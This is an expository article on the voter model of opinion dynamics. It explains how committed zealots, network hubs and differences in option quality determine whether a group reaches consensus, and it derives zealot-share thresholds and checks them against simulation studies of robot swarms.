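# How committed minorities shift consensus in the voter model, and when the weaker option wins

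## The voter model, zealots and options of unequal quality

The voter model is a mathematical model of how opinions spread by imitation. At each step, one randomly chosen member of a group copies the opinion of one randomly chosen contact. Suppose 1,000 people are choosing between two options, A and B. A is slightly better, and people pass it on slightly more readily than B, but a few dozen of the 1,000 hold B and will never give it up. Whether the group settles on A or B depends on how many of these holdouts there are, whom they know, how large A's advantage is, and whether people copy a single contact or weigh up several.

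### The copying rule

Peter Clifford and Aidan Sudbury published the rule in 1973, as a model of species competing for territory. Holley and Liggett (1975), in *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model*, gave it the name that stuck; Jung (2003), in *The Noisy Voter-Exclusion Process*, credits the two pairs with introducing it independently. Nothing in the mathematics depends on whether the two states are species or political parties. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, write the rule in two steps:

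1. Pick an agent (a member of the group) at random.
2. That agent adopts the opinion of a random neighbour, meaning one of the agents it has a link to.

At each update, the agent gives no weight to its own current opinion or to any evidence about the options. *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks* (Redner, 2017) describes such agents as having zero self-confidence. Agents here update one at a time. By convention, N updates in a group of N agents make up one unit of time, so each agent updates once per unit on average. *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) instead takes as its default a version in which all agents update simultaneously.

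A small case is easy to run by hand. Put six agents in a ring, so that agent 1 has links to 2 and 6, agent 2 to 1 and 3, and so on. Agents 1 to 4 start with A, agents 5 and 6 with B. One possible run goes like this:

| Update | Agent picked | Neighbour copied | Opinions of agents 1–6 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | A A A A B B |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | A A A B B B |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | A A A B B B |
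| 3 | 6 | 1 | A A A B B A |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | A A A B A A |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | A A A A A A |

Update 2 changes nothing, because agent 2 already agrees with the neighbour it copies. After update 5 every agent holds A, so no later update can change anything. A state that the process can enter but not leave is called an absorbing state. The voter model has two, everyone holding A and everyone holding B, and "consensus" means reaching either one.

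On a finite network in which every agent can reach every other through some chain of links, consensus is certain to come eventually. From any mixed state, some sequence of draws ends in unanimity, and even if that sequence is very unlikely, the process has unlimited time to produce it. When every agent is linked to every other and the group starts evenly split, Redner's formula gives an average time to consensus of N ln 2, where N is the number of agents. For 1,000 agents that is about 690 units of time, during which the typical agent updates nearly 700 times. The guarantee of consensus depends on the network being finite. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain in their review, *Opinion dynamics*, that on an infinite grid in three or more dimensions the two opinions coexist forever.

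### Why the starting share is the chance of winning

After update 4, only agent 4 in the ring still holds B and the other five agents hold A, yet B is as likely to gain a supporter at the next update as to lose one. B disappears, and the group reaches consensus on A, if the draw picks agent 4, which has probability 1/6. B gains a second supporter if the draw picks agent 3 or agent 5 and that agent then copies agent 4 rather than its other neighbour, which has probability 2 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

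The same balance holds beyond the ring, in any network where every agent has the same number of neighbours, k. When two linked agents disagree, the probability that the first copies the second at the next update is 1/N (the chance that the first is selected) times 1/k (the chance that it chooses that neighbour). The second copies the first with the same probability. The expected gain for A across each such link therefore equals the expected loss, so the expected share of A in the whole network stays at its starting value.

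Suppose many identical groups each start with a share x of their agents holding A and run to consensus. In each finished group the share of A is either 1 or 0, so the average share over all the groups is the fraction of groups in which A won. Since the average share stays at x, A wins with probability x. In the ring above, A started with four of the six agents and so had a two-thirds chance of winning. Likewise, a lone dissenter in a group of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of converting everybody.

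This is the baseline for what follows. It assumes that every agent is open to change, that all agents have the same number of neighbours, and that both opinions are equally easy to pass on. None of these assumptions holds in the question about the 1,000 people.

### Zealots

A zealot is an agent that never changes its opinion but that others can copy. Agents that can change their opinion are susceptible. Papers also call zealots stubborn, committed or inflexible agents. *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model* (2026), which connects the model to a standard process in population genetics, uses "frozen nodes" for zealots and "free voters" for susceptible agents.

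Under the two-step rule, zealots are never selected for an update in step 1, but they can still be copied in step 2. In a group of ten susceptible agents and two zealots for B, all linked to one another, an updating agent picks one of eleven others to copy, two of whom always hold B. If agent 5 in the earlier ring had been a zealot for B, update 4 in the table could not have happened, and unanimity for A would have been impossible.

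Zealots can be individuals or bots that constantly repeat one option to sway a population, as Njougouo, Tuci and colleagues (2024) mention in *On the role of zealots in a best-of-n problem*. In robotics, a zealot may be a machine that broadcasts its own opinion and ignores incoming messages. The model leaves out motives and describes a set of zealots only by their share of all agents, written ζ, and their positions in the network. The next section covers how ζ sets the average opinion when the options are equally good.

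### Degree, hubs and power laws

An agent's degree is the number of neighbours it has. Every agent in the ring has degree 2, but in real social networks most people have a modest number of contacts and a few have very many. An agent whose degree is far above the average is called a hub.

The degree distribution describes how unequal the degrees are by giving, for each k, the fraction of agents with exactly k neighbours. Researchers often idealise it as a power law, in which this fraction is proportional to 1/k^γ. Networks of this type are also called "scale-free". The exponent γ controls how fast large degrees become rare, and the closer it is to 2, the more unequal the degrees.

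Njougouo and colleagues set the smallest degree at 8 and count an agent as a hub if it has at least 60 neighbours. With these values and γ = 3.5, a network of 1,000 agents has about 6 hubs, and the best-connected agent has around 120 neighbours. With γ = 2.5, a network of the same size has about 45 hubs, and the best-connected agent can have several hundred neighbours. The most common degree is 8 in both networks. Starnini and colleagues note that when γ is 3 or less, the average of the squared degree grows without limit as the network gets larger, which changes the behaviour of many processes on networks, including epidemics.

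In the voter model, two linked agents with different numbers of neighbours copy each other with unequal probability. If a link joins a hub with 100 neighbours to an agent with 8, the hub copies the agent with probability 1/N × 1/100, while the agent copies the hub with probability 1/N × 1/8. As a result, the unweighted share of agents holding A no longer stays constant on average, and a hub's opinion has more influence than an ordinary agent's (a later section shows how much more).

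Results about hubs depend on the copying rule as well as the network. In a related model, the invasion process, the agent picked first imposes its opinion on a random neighbour instead of copying the neighbour's. The two rules are equivalent only when all agents have the same number of neighbours. When the numbers differ, Sood and colleagues find that a hub is a bad place to start spreading an opinion under the invasion process.

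### Option quality

In the original voter model, no opinion is better than another. The version with unequal options comes largely from work on robot swarms, where engineers wanted simple robots to agree on the best of several sites, and its mechanism is borrowed from honeybees. A scout bee advertises a possible nest site with a waggle dance, and dances longer for a better site. Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2014), in *Self-Organized Collective Decision Making*, used this mechanism in their weighted voter model. A simulated robot visits the site it currently favours, estimates its quality, returns to the nest and advertises the site for a time that is on average proportional to that quality. Then it adopts the opinion of a random neighbour that is also advertising, and goes to inspect that site.

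The better site gains ground only because the robots advertising it stay in the nest longer, and so have more chances to be copied before they reconsider. No robot compares two sites. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) describes swarms whose members measure quality very noisily but still reliably agree on the better option, at least as long as nothing else interferes.

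Njougouo and colleagues put the advantage directly into the copying step. Each option has a quality, and Q is the quality of the weaker option B divided by that of the better option A, so it lies between 0 and 1. An agent with a neighbours holding A and b neighbours holding B copies A with probability

a / (a + Q·b)

and copies B otherwise. With Q = 1 this is the ordinary voter model. With Q = 0.9 and five neighbours on each side, the agent copies A with probability 5/9.5, about 52.6%, and B with probability 47.4%.

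That edge makes little difference in a small group but a great deal in a large one. Redner solved a closely related model, in which agents holding the weaker opinion are selected to update 1 + s times as often. If everyone is linked to everyone else and a group of N agents starts evenly split, the favoured opinion wins with a probability of roughly 1/(1 + e^(−sN/2)). For an advantage of 10% (s = 0.1), that is 62% in a group of ten, 99% in a group of 100, and almost 100% in a group of 1,000. Njougouo and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with Q = 0.9 and 1,000 agents on a power-law network. Without zealots, all 30 runs from an even split ended with every agent holding A. A large group following the weighted voter model is therefore rather good at finding the better option when nobody is stubborn, which raises the question of how many zealots it takes to prevent this.

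Quality in this model means transmission strength, so the "better" option is the one that passes more readily from one agent to the next. For bees and well-designed robots, quality tracks merit, because the dancers have inspected the sites and dance longer for good ones, but among people it may not. Njougouo and colleagues suggest that mass media reach could play the part of quality in human groups, and an opinion can reach many people without being true. If a catchy rumour spreads more readily than its correction, the rumour is option A, the correction is option B, and the zealots for the "weaker" option are the people who keep repeating the facts. Truth or merit matters only if it makes an opinion spread better. Whether the majority ends up correct is a separate question, and *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) examines how a majority's accuracy changes when committed camps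 compete for influence.

### Mean-field approximations

Tracking 1,000 agents and their individual neighbours exactly is impractical by hand, so most formulas in this field come from a mean-field approximation, which replaces each agent's actual neighbours with the population average. In the six-agent ring, agent 2 starts with two neighbours who hold A, while agent 5 starts with one who holds A and one who holds B. A mean-field calculation treats every agent as if two-thirds of its neighbours held A and one-third held B.

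The state of the whole group then shrinks to a single number, the share a of agents who hold A. An agent that updates holds A afterwards with probability a/(a + Q(1 − a)). It held A beforehand with probability a. So per unit of time the share changes by

a/(a + Q(1 − a)) − a.

At an even split with Q = 0.9, the expression equals 0.526 − 0.5, a gain for A of about 2.6 percentage points. It is positive for every mixed group as long as Q is below 1, so A's share rises until the group reaches consensus on A.

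When Q = 1, the approximation gives a change of exactly zero, so a group that starts at 50–50 stays there forever. A real finite group always reaches consensus, by chance alone. The approximation misses this because it averages out chance, along with any clustering of like-minded neighbours. Ignoring chance is harmless when the group is large and something pushes it steadily in one direction, but it causes serious errors in small groups or when the forces nearly cancel.

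The heterogeneous mean-field approximation is a finer version for networks with hubs. It groups agents by degree and keeps a separate average for each group, assuming that agents of the same degree behave alike. It also accounts for a randomly chosen neighbour being more likely to be a hub than a randomly chosen agent is.

These approximations work well in some settings and poorly in others. Valentini and colleagues found good agreement between their equations and 1,000 simulation runs of 1,000 robots each, but every robot could hear every other, as the approximation assumes. Zakir and colleagues tested their equations on 50 physical robots. The basic equations matched the swarm's behaviour only qualitatively, and close numerical agreement required extra terms for the time robots spend exploring and broadcasting. In *The voter model on the hyperbolic graph*, Fernley and Hirsch (2026) proved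 that the heterogeneous version correctly predicts how the time to consensus grows with the size of a certain power-law network, even though its agents are mostly linked to others nearby. They also note that the same prediction fails on random networks with barely enough links to hold a large component together, and conclude that there is no simple general rule for when it works.

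## How zealots set the average opinion when the options are equally good

When two options are equally good (Q = 1) and there are no zealots, an opinion's chance of winning equals its starting share. This no longer holds with even one zealot, and the outcome then depends on whether all the zealots hold the same opinion or each opinion has some of its own.

### Zealots on one side only

Mobilia (2003), in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, put one biased voter into an infinite grid of ordinary voters. Its neighbours could change its opinion, but it also returned spontaneously to its favoured opinion at a fixed rate. It was therefore not a zealot in the strict sense, and *Commitment versus persuasion in the three-party constrained voter model* (2012) describes it as a biased voter whose state is not fixed. Its bias was still enough to bring an infinite line or an infinite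 flat grid round to the favoured opinion, and the strength of that bias hardly mattered in the long run. Progress on the flat grid was so slow that halving the remaining disagreement meant squaring the time already elapsed.

In three or more dimensions, the zealot's influence faded with distance. Mobilia worked out one case that started from an even split, in which an agent four links from the zealot ended up with only about a 52% chance of sharing its opinion.

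An agent's opinion can be traced back to the neighbour it copied, then to the neighbour that agent had copied, and so on. This chain of sources is a random walk, and the number of dimensions determines whether it must reach the zealot. On a line or a two-dimensional grid, a random walk is certain to reach every site eventually, so every chain leads to the zealot. In three dimensions, some walks never reach it.

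On a finite connected network, a random walk eventually reaches every node, so one fixed zealot for A brings a group of any finite size to agreement on A. The same conclusion follows from the absorbing states, because the zealot rules out unanimity for B and leaves unanimity for A as the only absorbing state. *Breaking co-existence* (Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) starts from this result.

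Extra zealots on the same side only change how long agreement takes. Suppose every agent is linked to every other. Copying among susceptible agents still cancels out on average, so only copying from zealots shifts the average opinion. An agent holding B copies a zealot with probability ζ per unit of time, so the expected share of B shrinks in proportion to e^(−ζt). With 10 zealots among 1,000 agents, that share halves about every 69 units of time. With 100 zealots, it halves about every 7.

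Full agreement takes longer, because the last few holdouts have to convert too. Kitching and colleagues give an exact formula for the average time to full agreement in a family of copying rules that includes the voter model. For 1,000 agents, with every susceptible agent starting on the opposing side, the average is about 1,640 units of time with one zealot, 313 with ten and 51 with a hundred. *Analytic treatment of consensus achievement in the single-type zealotry voter model* (Fudolig and Esguerra, 2014) found that the time grows in proportion to the population and, once there are many zealots, falls as a power of their number.

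They also found that zealots generally speed up consensus, except when a few of them face a vast majority. The lone zealot against 999 is an extreme example. If it were an ordinary agent, its opinion would usually die out within a few units of time, leaving the group unanimous. Because the zealot never changes its opinion, the group can reach consensus only after all 999 others have adopted it.

### Zealots on both sides

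If A and B each have at least one zealot, neither can win over the whole group. Instead, the share of the group holding each opinion keeps fluctuating around an average.

Let a be the share of all agents who hold A, as before, and let ζ_A and ζ_B be the shares of all agents who are zealots for A and for B. Together they make up ζ. Opinion A gains a supporter when the agent picked is a susceptible holder of B (probability 1 − a − ζ_B) and copies a holder of A (probability a). It loses one when the agent picked is a susceptible holder of A (probability a − ζ_A) and copies a holder of B (probability 1 − a). Per unit of time, the share of A therefore changes by

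(1 − a − ζ_B)·a − (a − ζ_A)·(1 − a) = ζ_A − ζ·a.

The term a(1 − a), which stands for ordinary agents copying one another, appears once with each sign and drops out. The change is zero when

a = ζ_A / (ζ_A + ζ_B).

In the long run, the average share of the population holding an opinion equals that opinion's share of the zealots. This result doesn't depend on the starting opinions or the population size.

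Take 1,000 agents, of whom 20 are zealots for A and 10 are zealots for B. In the long run, A averages 20/30 of the population, or about 667 agents, made up of the 20 zealots and 647 of the 970 susceptible agents. Suppose all 970 start out holding B. The distance to the long-run average shrinks in proportion to e^(−ζt), and ζ is 0.03, so the distance halves about every 23 units of time. After 100 units, A has about 634 supporters on average. If all 970 had started with A, the average number of supporters would have fallen towards the same 667.

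A larger population takes longer to approach its final average, but the final average itself doesn't depend on population size. In a population of one million, the same 30 zealots would still produce an average of two-thirds, but each halving would take about 23,000 units of time instead of 23.

Tracing opinions backwards gives the same answer. Every chain of sources now ends at a zealot. If all 30 zealots are equally likely to be the end point, 20 out of 30 chains end at a zealot for A. On a real network, some zealots are easier to reach than others, so the formula could fail.

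### How far the split swings

An average of 50% could describe a group that is always close to an even split, or one that alternates between near unanimity for A and near unanimity for B, spending half its time in each. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) shows that the spread of opinion around this average depends on the number of zealots. With Z zealots on each side and all agents linked to one another, the long-run distribution of opinion is close to a bell curve centered on the even split once Z is more than a handful. The curve's width is proportional to 1/√Z and does not depend on the size of the population. With only one zealot on each side, every split is equally likely.

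An exact formula is also available. If there are n susceptible agents, Z_A zealots for A and Z_B for B, the long-run probability that exactly k susceptible agents hold A is

P(k) = C(Z_A + k − 1, k) · C(Z_B + n − k − 1, n − k) / C(Z_A + Z_B + n − 1, n),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of m. *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model* has a short derivation. In the long run the group must move from k supporters to k + 1 as often as it moves back, which fixes the ratio of each probability to the next. With one zealot on each side, both terms on top equal 1 and P(k) is 1/(n + 1) for every k, which is the flat distribution.

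Mobilia and colleagues simulated 1,000 voters with between 2 and 512 zealots in equal camps. For those numbers, the exact formula gives the following:

| Zealots on each side | Standard deviation of A's share among susceptible agents | Time A spends between 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.9 points | 20% |
| 4 | 16.7 points | 42% |
| 16 | 8.8 points | 74% |
| 64 | 4.7 points | 97% |
| 256 | 3.2 points | over 99% |

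Quadrupling the number of zealots roughly halves the swings, but this rule no longer holds once zealots make up half the population. Another set of simulations tested five different splits of 180 zealots, from 90 against 90 to 162 against 18, and the average matched the ratio formula each time.

Since the number of zealots sets the width, the fraction needed to hold the swings to a given size falls as the population N grows, in proportion to 1/N. (The discussion at the end of the 2007 paper has 1/√N, which does not fit its own main result.)

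Mobilia and colleagues conclude that a few zealots can prevent consensus and even a robust majority. One zealot on each side is enough to prevent consensus in a population of any size, but it doesn't prevent large majorities. One opinion or the other still has over 90% of the susceptible agents a fifth of the time. Such a lead also lasts, because opinion returns towards its average on a timescale of 1/ζ, which here is 500 units of time for 1,000 agents and 50 million for 100 million agents. Anyone watching the larger population would see a stable majority, even though the long-run average is an even split. Keeping 1,000 agents close to 50–50 most of the time takes dozens of zealots.

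When the camps of zealots are unequal, the larger one can hold a robust majority, as it does with 20 zealots against 10. In *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2025) derive the probability that the larger camp's opinion has a majority at a given moment, in the limit of a large population. It is 97% for 20 against 10 and 75% for 2 against 1, although the larger camp's opinion has an average share of two-thirds in both cases. The average is the same because it depends on the ratio of the two camps, but the group stays near it more reliably when both camps are larger. They also prove that the probability of a majority always exceeds the larger camp's share of the zealots.

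The 2007 paper was partly an attempt to explain elections. The winner's share in the US presidential contests it considers, from 1876 to 2004, ranged from 47.8% to just over 61%, and opinion in a simulated group with a suitable number of zealots varies over a similar range. Mobilia and colleagues suggest that zealots may be why so many democracies have narrow majorities. Starnini and colleagues describe European survey data in which the distribution of opinions hardly changes from year to year, while separate surveys that follow the same people show that individuals often change their minds. A voter model with zealots behaves this way too, but many other models might as well.

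The size of real election swings is harder to reconcile with the formula. If 5% of an electorate of 100 million were committed to each side, the standard deviation of the vote share would be about 0.02 percentage points, so results would barely change between elections. Swings of several points require either a tiny number of effective zealots or something the model leaves out, such as news that moves many people at once.

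Position matters as well. When Mobilia and colleagues put two opposing zealots next to each other on a square grid, their influences largely cancelled, and the group spent most of its time near unanimity for one side or the other. The same two zealots placed far apart kept it much more mixed. (How unequal degrees alter the fluctuations is a matter for the section on hubs.)

### The same mathematics in genetics

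The Moran process is a standard model of how the variants of a gene spread through a population of fixed size. *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model* uses a version in which each step picks an individual and a partner. Their offspring inherits one parent's gene, occasionally mutates, and replaces the first individual. Replacement corresponds to an agent updating its opinion, and inheriting the partner's gene corresponds to copying a neighbour. Mutation corresponds to the influence of zealots, because it keeps reintroducing a variant that would otherwise die out.

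Mutation and zealots are exactly equivalent when everyone can interact with everyone else. With two variants and n individuals, a mutation rate of 1/(2n) in each direction has the same effect as one zealot on each side, and every mixture is equally likely. Below that rate one variant usually dominates, and above it both are usually common. In a population of 1,000, a mutation rate of about 0.5% is equivalent to ten zealots on each side. *Shannon information criterion for low-high diversity transition in Moran and Voter models* (2021) had already shown this equivalence for two variants on networks where all agents have the same number of connections. The 2026 paper extends it to any number of variants or election candidates.

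A group with no zealots, whose members occasionally make errors when copying each other's opinions, can show exactly the same pattern of opinion shares over time as a group with a few zealots in each camp. Finding that pattern in data is therefore not evidence that zealots exist.

### Adding zealots to steer a group

If the average opinion depends only on the ratio between the zealot camps, anyone who can add zealots can set that average. *Towards control of opinion diversity by introducing zealots* (Vendeville, Guedj and Zhou, 2022) proposes adding zealots to make opinions more diverse in an online echo chamber, meaning a group whose zealots are all on one side.

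The ratio formula also holds on any connected network if the zealots are placed at random and the result is averaged over all possible placements. The proof uses the backward-tracing argument, since random placement makes every zealot equally likely to be the end of a chain. The formula was tested in 500 simulations on each of four types of network, with 100 agents, 20 zealots on one side and 40 on the other. The average error was 0.8% when everyone was linked to everyone, and 4.7% on the sparsest of the networks with hubs. A particular placement can do much better or worse than the average, so choosing positions is a separate problem.

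To give B a long-run average share p in a group with Z_A zealots for A, the number of zealots for B has to be

Z_B = Z_A · p/(1 − p).

If A has 10 zealots, it takes 10 zealots for B to produce an even split and 90 to give B a 90% share, whether the group has 500 members or 50,000. The result is the same whether the new zealots are outsiders or converted members, although the group may have too few members to convert.

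The formula gives only the average opinion. If an echo chamber has a single zealot and a moderator adds one on the other side, the average meets the 50% target, but the group is as likely to be at 95% as at 50%. A large group may also take a very long time to move at all. Zealots that everyone can hear keep the group closer to the average and move it sooner. According to *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model*, if n susceptible agents have d random contacts each but are all linked to every zealot, each zealot has roughly the effect of n/d zealots in a fully linked group. With 1,000 susceptible agents and 20 contacts each, one zealot has the effect of about 50. The average stays the same because both camps gain equally.

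Vendeville and colleagues also consider a backfire effect, in which exposure to opposing views hardens people in their own. In their version, every zealot added for B turns a number b of susceptible agents, less than one on average, into zealots for A. The number required becomes

Z_B = p·Z_A / (1 − p − p·b).

If the backfire rate b is 0.5, an even split against 10 zealots for A takes 20 zealots for B instead of 10. The increase is much larger for high targets. For a 90% share, a backfire rate of 0.1 raises the requirement from 90 zealots to 900. A target share p of 1/(1 + b) or more is out of reach, because each added zealot creates too much opposition. With b = 0.5, no number of zealots can bring B's average up to two-thirds.

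The weight these figures deserve depends on whether people really react this way, and the evidence is mixed. Starnini and colleagues cite a field experiment on Twitter in which conservatives became more extreme after a bot showed them opposing content. They also describe controlled experiments in which people moved towards a source more often than away from it, and a follow-up that found weak signs of movement away only when strong disagreement coincided with ideological difference. They conclude that backfire is "far from universal". The steering model also assumes that people become permanently immovable, which is a stronger reaction than the shifts in views these experiments measured.

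## How many zealots outweigh a better option

When two options are equally good, zealots for one side eventually convert the whole group, however few they are. If the opposing option is better, meaning that people copy it more readily, it can persist against up to a certain number of zealots. In the simplest case, that number depends only on the quality ratio Q.

### The threshold

Suppose every agent can copy every other, and all the zealots back the weaker option B. They make up a share ζ of the group, and a is again the share of all agents who hold A. Only susceptible agents can hold A, and each of them does so after an update with probability a/(a + Q(1 − a)). When A gains supporters as fast as it loses them,

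a = (1 − ζ) · a/(a + Q(1 − a)).

This is the voter-model case of a more general equation by Njougouo and colleagues. One solution is a = 0. To find the other, divide both sides by a, which leaves a + Q(1 − a) = 1 − ζ, and solve for a:

a* = 1 − ζ/(1 − Q).

*How Social Network Structure Impacts the Ability of Zealots* (Tunstall, 2024) derives the same result as a formula. B's share, counting its zealots, is ζ/(1 − Q), up to a maximum of 100%. B has a majority when ζ is above (1 − Q)/2, and A dies out when ζ reaches 1 − Q.

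| Quality ratio Q | Zealot share above which B has a majority | Zealot share at which A dies out | B supporters per zealot, including the zealot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 1% | 100 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 10% | 10 |
| 0.75 | 12.5% | 25% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 2 |

The entry for Q = 0.9 and 5% zealots can be checked by starting from an even split, where an updating agent ends up with A 52.6% of the time. Susceptible agents are 95% of the group, so A's share stays at 52.6% of 95%, or 50%.

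In a group of 1,000 with Q = 0.9, 30 zealots give B an average of 300 supporters. The other 270 are converts, most of whom got their opinion from another convert. In the steady state, an average supporter of A is copied once per unit of time, just enough to replace it when it next updates. A supporter of B is copied only Q times. The 30 zealots therefore maintain 27 direct converts, who maintain about 24 more, and so on. Including the zealots, the total is 30 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 300. At Q = 0.5, each group of converts is half the size of the one before, so each zealot maintains only one convert on average.

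As Q approaches 1, the chain gets longer without limit and both thresholds shrink to zero. This agrees with the result for equal options, where any fixed share of zealots on one side is enough.

A's steady-state share falls linearly as zealots are added, with no sudden tipping point. This share doesn't depend on how many agents start with A, as long as some do. A gains supporters on average when its share is below a* and loses them when it is above. With Q = 0.9 and 5% zealots, the gap to the steady state eventually halves about every 13 units of time. With 9% zealots, close to the threshold, each halving takes about 63 units.

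If the zealots leave while A still has a reasonable number of supporters, A recovers. Once A has lost its last supporter, it can't come back, because nobody is left to copy it from. Tunstall points out that zealots could exploit this by moving in steps. If they make up 10% of the group, they can move the whole group to an option with 90% of the original's quality, then to one 90% as good as that, and so on. After seven steps the group agrees on an option with 48% of the original quality. Reaching that option in a single step would take 52% zealots. The strategy fails if anyone remembers or rediscovers the original option.

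### Small groups and sparse networks

The formula describes a very large group, where chance doesn't affect the outcome. *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* (2020) proves that, without zealots, the probability of consensus on the non-preferred opinion falls exponentially with the size of the network. But a larger network doesn't protect the better option against a fixed share of zealots. In a group of a million with Q = 0.9, 100,000 zealots still eliminate A.

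In a finite group with zealots only for B, A must eventually die out even below the threshold, because unanimity for B is the only absorbing state. This can take so long that the eventual extinction has no practical importance. For 1,000 agents with Q = 0.9 and 50 zealots, a standard estimate for such processes puts the average wait at more than 200 million units of time. With 90 zealots, the formula predicts that A keeps 10% of the group, but ordinary fluctuations are large enough to eliminate it within a few hundred units.

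The size of those fluctuations follows from the same chain of converts. As long as B is well short of unanimity, the number of B supporters has a standard deviation of about √(Q·Z)/(1 − Q), where Z is the number of zealots. For Q = 0.9 and 50 zealots, B averages 500 supporters, with a standard deviation of about 67.

Tunstall simulated groups of 500 and 1,000 agents, and the results closely matched a full calculation of the spread in B's support. The calculation includes one zealot for A so that B can never win permanently. In one case, a single zealot in a group of 1,000 promoted B, which had Q = 0.99. The formula gives B an average of 10% of the group, or 100 supporters. But the standard deviation is also about 100, and the most likely number of converts at any moment is zero, so support for B comes in occasional waves rather than holding steady near 10%.

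Chance matters most where a network breaks up into small pieces. Tunstall also studied networks of 10,000 agents in which every pair was equally likely to be linked. Like typical human networks, these had long-range links, but they had hardly any clustering, which means that two friends of the same person were rarely friends with each other. Human networks typically have a lot of it, so these simulations test the effect of sparse connections but not of close-knit circles.

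If agents have few links, many belong to small fragments cut off from the rest. If a fragment includes or touches a zealot and has no other connection to the main network, all of it eventually adopts B, whatever B's quality. With Q = 0.3 and 30% zealots, the formula gives B 43% of a fully linked group. At an average of about 1.4 links per agent, Tunstall's equation for fragments gives B 77%. With no links, B has only the 30% who are zealots. B therefore does best at an intermediate level of contact, where zealots can reach most agents but A's supporters can't reinforce one another across the whole network. Most people belong to one large connected network, so this matters mainly for small, isolated communities.

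### Louder zealots

So far a zealot has been no more persuasive than any other supporter of B. Real campaigners, and particularly automated accounts, may repeat their message far more often than ordinary people do. Suppose each zealot is copied with weight m, whatever the quality of its option, while an ordinary supporter of A has weight 1 and an ordinary supporter of B has weight Q. The probability of copying A becomes

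a / (a + Q(1 − ζ − a) + m·ζ),

and the same steps as before lead to

a* = 1 − ζ − m·ζ/(1 − Q).

A now dies out when ζ reaches (1 − Q)/(m + 1 − Q), and B gains its majority at half that share. Setting m = Q recovers the original thresholds.

| Weight of each zealot | A dies out, Q = 0.9 | A dies out, Q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| m = Q (as loud as other B supporters) | 10% | 50% |
| m = 1 (as loud as A supporters) | 9.1% | 33.3% |
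| m = 2 | 4.8% | 20% |
| m = 10 | 1.0% | 4.8% |

When each zealot has weight m = 10, 48 zealots in a group of 1,000 can eliminate an option twice as good as theirs (Q = 0.5). At normal weight, it takes 500. A zealot with weight m maintains m direct converts, and each of those starts a chain of further converts, so the weight multiplies the zealot's whole following.

The calculation assumes that people never discount a source for repeating itself. If they start ignoring an account that posts ten times as often, its effective weight may be much closer to 1. So m should measure how often people copy the zealot, which may differ considerably from how often it speaks.

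### Zealots for the better option

If A has zealots too, it can no longer die out. Let ζ_A and ζ_B be the shares of the two camps. The total share of A is then the sum of its zealots and its susceptible supporters:

a = ζ_A + (1 − ζ_A − ζ_B) · a/(a + Q(1 − a)).

Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation with one positive solution:

(1 − Q)·a² + (ζ_B + Q·ζ_A − (1 − Q))·a − Q·ζ_A = 0.

With Q = 1, the squared term disappears and the equation reduces to the ratio formula for equal options.

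At Q = 0.9 and 10% zealots for B, A dies out if it has no zealots. If 2% of the group are zealots for A, the equation becomes a² + 0.18a − 0.18 = 0, and A recovers to 34.4%. Putting 0.344 back into the copying rule confirms this. An updating agent ends up with A 36.8% of the time, and 36.8% of the 88% who are susceptible is 32.4%. Adding the 2% who are zealots for A gives 34.4%.

The first few zealots for A make the most difference. In a group of 1,000, 5 of them raise A's share from zero to 19%, and 20 raise it to 34%, but it takes 56 to reach an even split. Setting a to one half in the quadratic gives a simple condition for B to have the majority:

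ζ_B > (1 − Q)/2 + Q·ζ_A.

Each additional zealot for A therefore offsets only Q zealots for B, which is slightly less than one when the options are similar. Because A is the better option, susceptible agents copy it more often than B at an even split, and so would hold it more than half the time anyway. Turning one of them into a permanent A supporter thus adds less support for A than turning one into a permanent B supporter adds for B.

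### Simulations of quality against numbers

Two studies from 2020 pitted quality against numbers in simulated robot swarms. Prasetyo, De Masi and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of differential quality and differential zealotry in the best-of-n problem*, gave the better option between 1 and 2 times the quality of the weaker one. Its zealots made up 1.25%, 2.5% or 5% of the swarm, and the weaker option had between 1 and 10 times as many. Combined with two swarm sizes, 100 and 1,000, that came to 1,260 settings, each simulated 100 times. (Both studies label the weaker option A; here A remains the better one.)

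The simulated robots followed the weighted voter model described earlier, alternating between exploring a site and advertising it. They did not apply the weighted copying formula, but their steady state is the same as if they had. Supporters of A are heard more and reconsider less often. When the flows in both directions are equal, the length of a robot's full cycle cancels out, leaving only the ratio of advertising times, which is Q. The quadratic can therefore be used to predict the results of these simulations.

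The first tests used 100 robots, with A twice as good as B and zealots for A making up 5% of the swarm. When zealots for B also made up 5%, the swarm came close to consensus on A. With 25% for B it hovered near an even split, and with 50% it leaned towards B. The quadratic predicts shares of 90%, 54% and 20% for A in these cases, which fits the results well.

Prasetyo and colleagues mapped the indifference curve, their name for the line along which neither option has a majority, over the full range of settings. The curve was in the same place for 100 robots as for 1,000, as expected if the outcome depends on the share of zealots rather than their number.

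They also conclude, more surprisingly, that individuals committed to the right option could make a swarm more vulnerable to zealots for the wrong one. This seems to come from how they set up the comparison. One axis of their maps is the ratio of B's zealots to A's, so at a ratio of 6, raising A's zealots from 1.25% to 5% also raises B's from 7.5% to 30%. If B's zealots stay at 30% and A is twice as good, the same increase in A's zealots raises A's share from 42% to 46%. In this model, extra zealots for A always help A if the number for B stays the same.

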